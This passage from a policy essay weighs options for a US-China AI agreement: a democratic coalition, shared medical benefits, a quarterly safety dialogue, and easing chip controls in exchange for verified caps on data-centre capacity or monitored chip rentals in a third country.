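Amodei's coalition is more promising for third countries than for China. Members would coordinate testing, defend one another against hostile AI and approve each other's medicines more quickly. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, but would have to reject AI-powered repression. India or Brazil might find these terms attractive, but the condition on repression would probably keep China from joining. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he also wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments that don't, so China would have reason to see the coalition as an alliance against it. Countries outside the first group could suffer too. Sinha points out that India, which he puts in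 third place, would be affected by every measure meant to slow China.

Sharing benefits would address one of Liu's fears, that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves. Washington could, for example, promise Chinese patients medicines discovered by American AI, or promise Chinese universities access to certain models for science. It would give up little by sharing results such as drugs, but sharing models would make American officials worry about weapons research and distillation. Medicines are also unlikely to reassure a government whose main worry is military inferiority. Shared benefits could make a deal easier to defend at home, but they probably wouldn't be enough to secure one.

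Narrow safety deals are the easiest to combine with a lead. The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, published by the China newsletter Sinocism, offers a model. Bessent and He Lifeng would meet quarterly in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. The agenda would include nuclear command, incident reports, financial stability and biological threats such as mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. The dialogue would not try to settle the technological competition, and neither country would have to give up its policies for winning it.

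The Center for American Progress argues that cooperation requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust, and narrow deals meet that requirement. They would also be more likely to last if officials kept them out of trade disputes, though Bessent and He handle both. But these deals are limited because they don't require either country to slow down. RealClearWire (2025) suggests going further by competing freely on commercial AI, drug discovery and even drones, and making a deal only to prevent superintelligence. That line is attractive in principle but hard to draw, because companies also use the general models they sell today to build more powerful successors.

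Relaxing chip controls in exchange for verified limits is the only bargain of the four that directly addresses both China's complaint and the pace of development. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simple cap on the gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Satellites and power records could check it fairly well. But a gigawatt can run about 700,000 H100s, enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs at California's threshold, so a cap on new construction would leave both countries able to train dangerous models. It would also preserve the American advantage in compute. For Beijing to consider the cap fair, negotiators would have to allow China more new capacity than the United States and relax the controls enough for China to fill that capacity with good chips.

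American officials would reasonably object that China could accept the chips and then leave the agreement. Allies would also have less reason to make their own companies give up Chinese customers if they expected Washington to trade the controls away.

Renting out chips could reduce the first risk. Instead of selling chips to China, the United States could license Chinese companies to use a large number of them in monitored data centres in a third country, such as Singapore. The licence would cover more chips in steps as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping the agreed limits, and Washington could cut off access if China broke them. The American chip rule of November 2026 already requires licences for rentals of this size, so the government could start without a new law. China would gain computing power without trusting a promise about future sales, but it would still depend on a supplier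 that could cut off its access, which Beijing has been trying to avoid. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something Washington couldn't take back as easily, such as machines that would let China make better chips itself.
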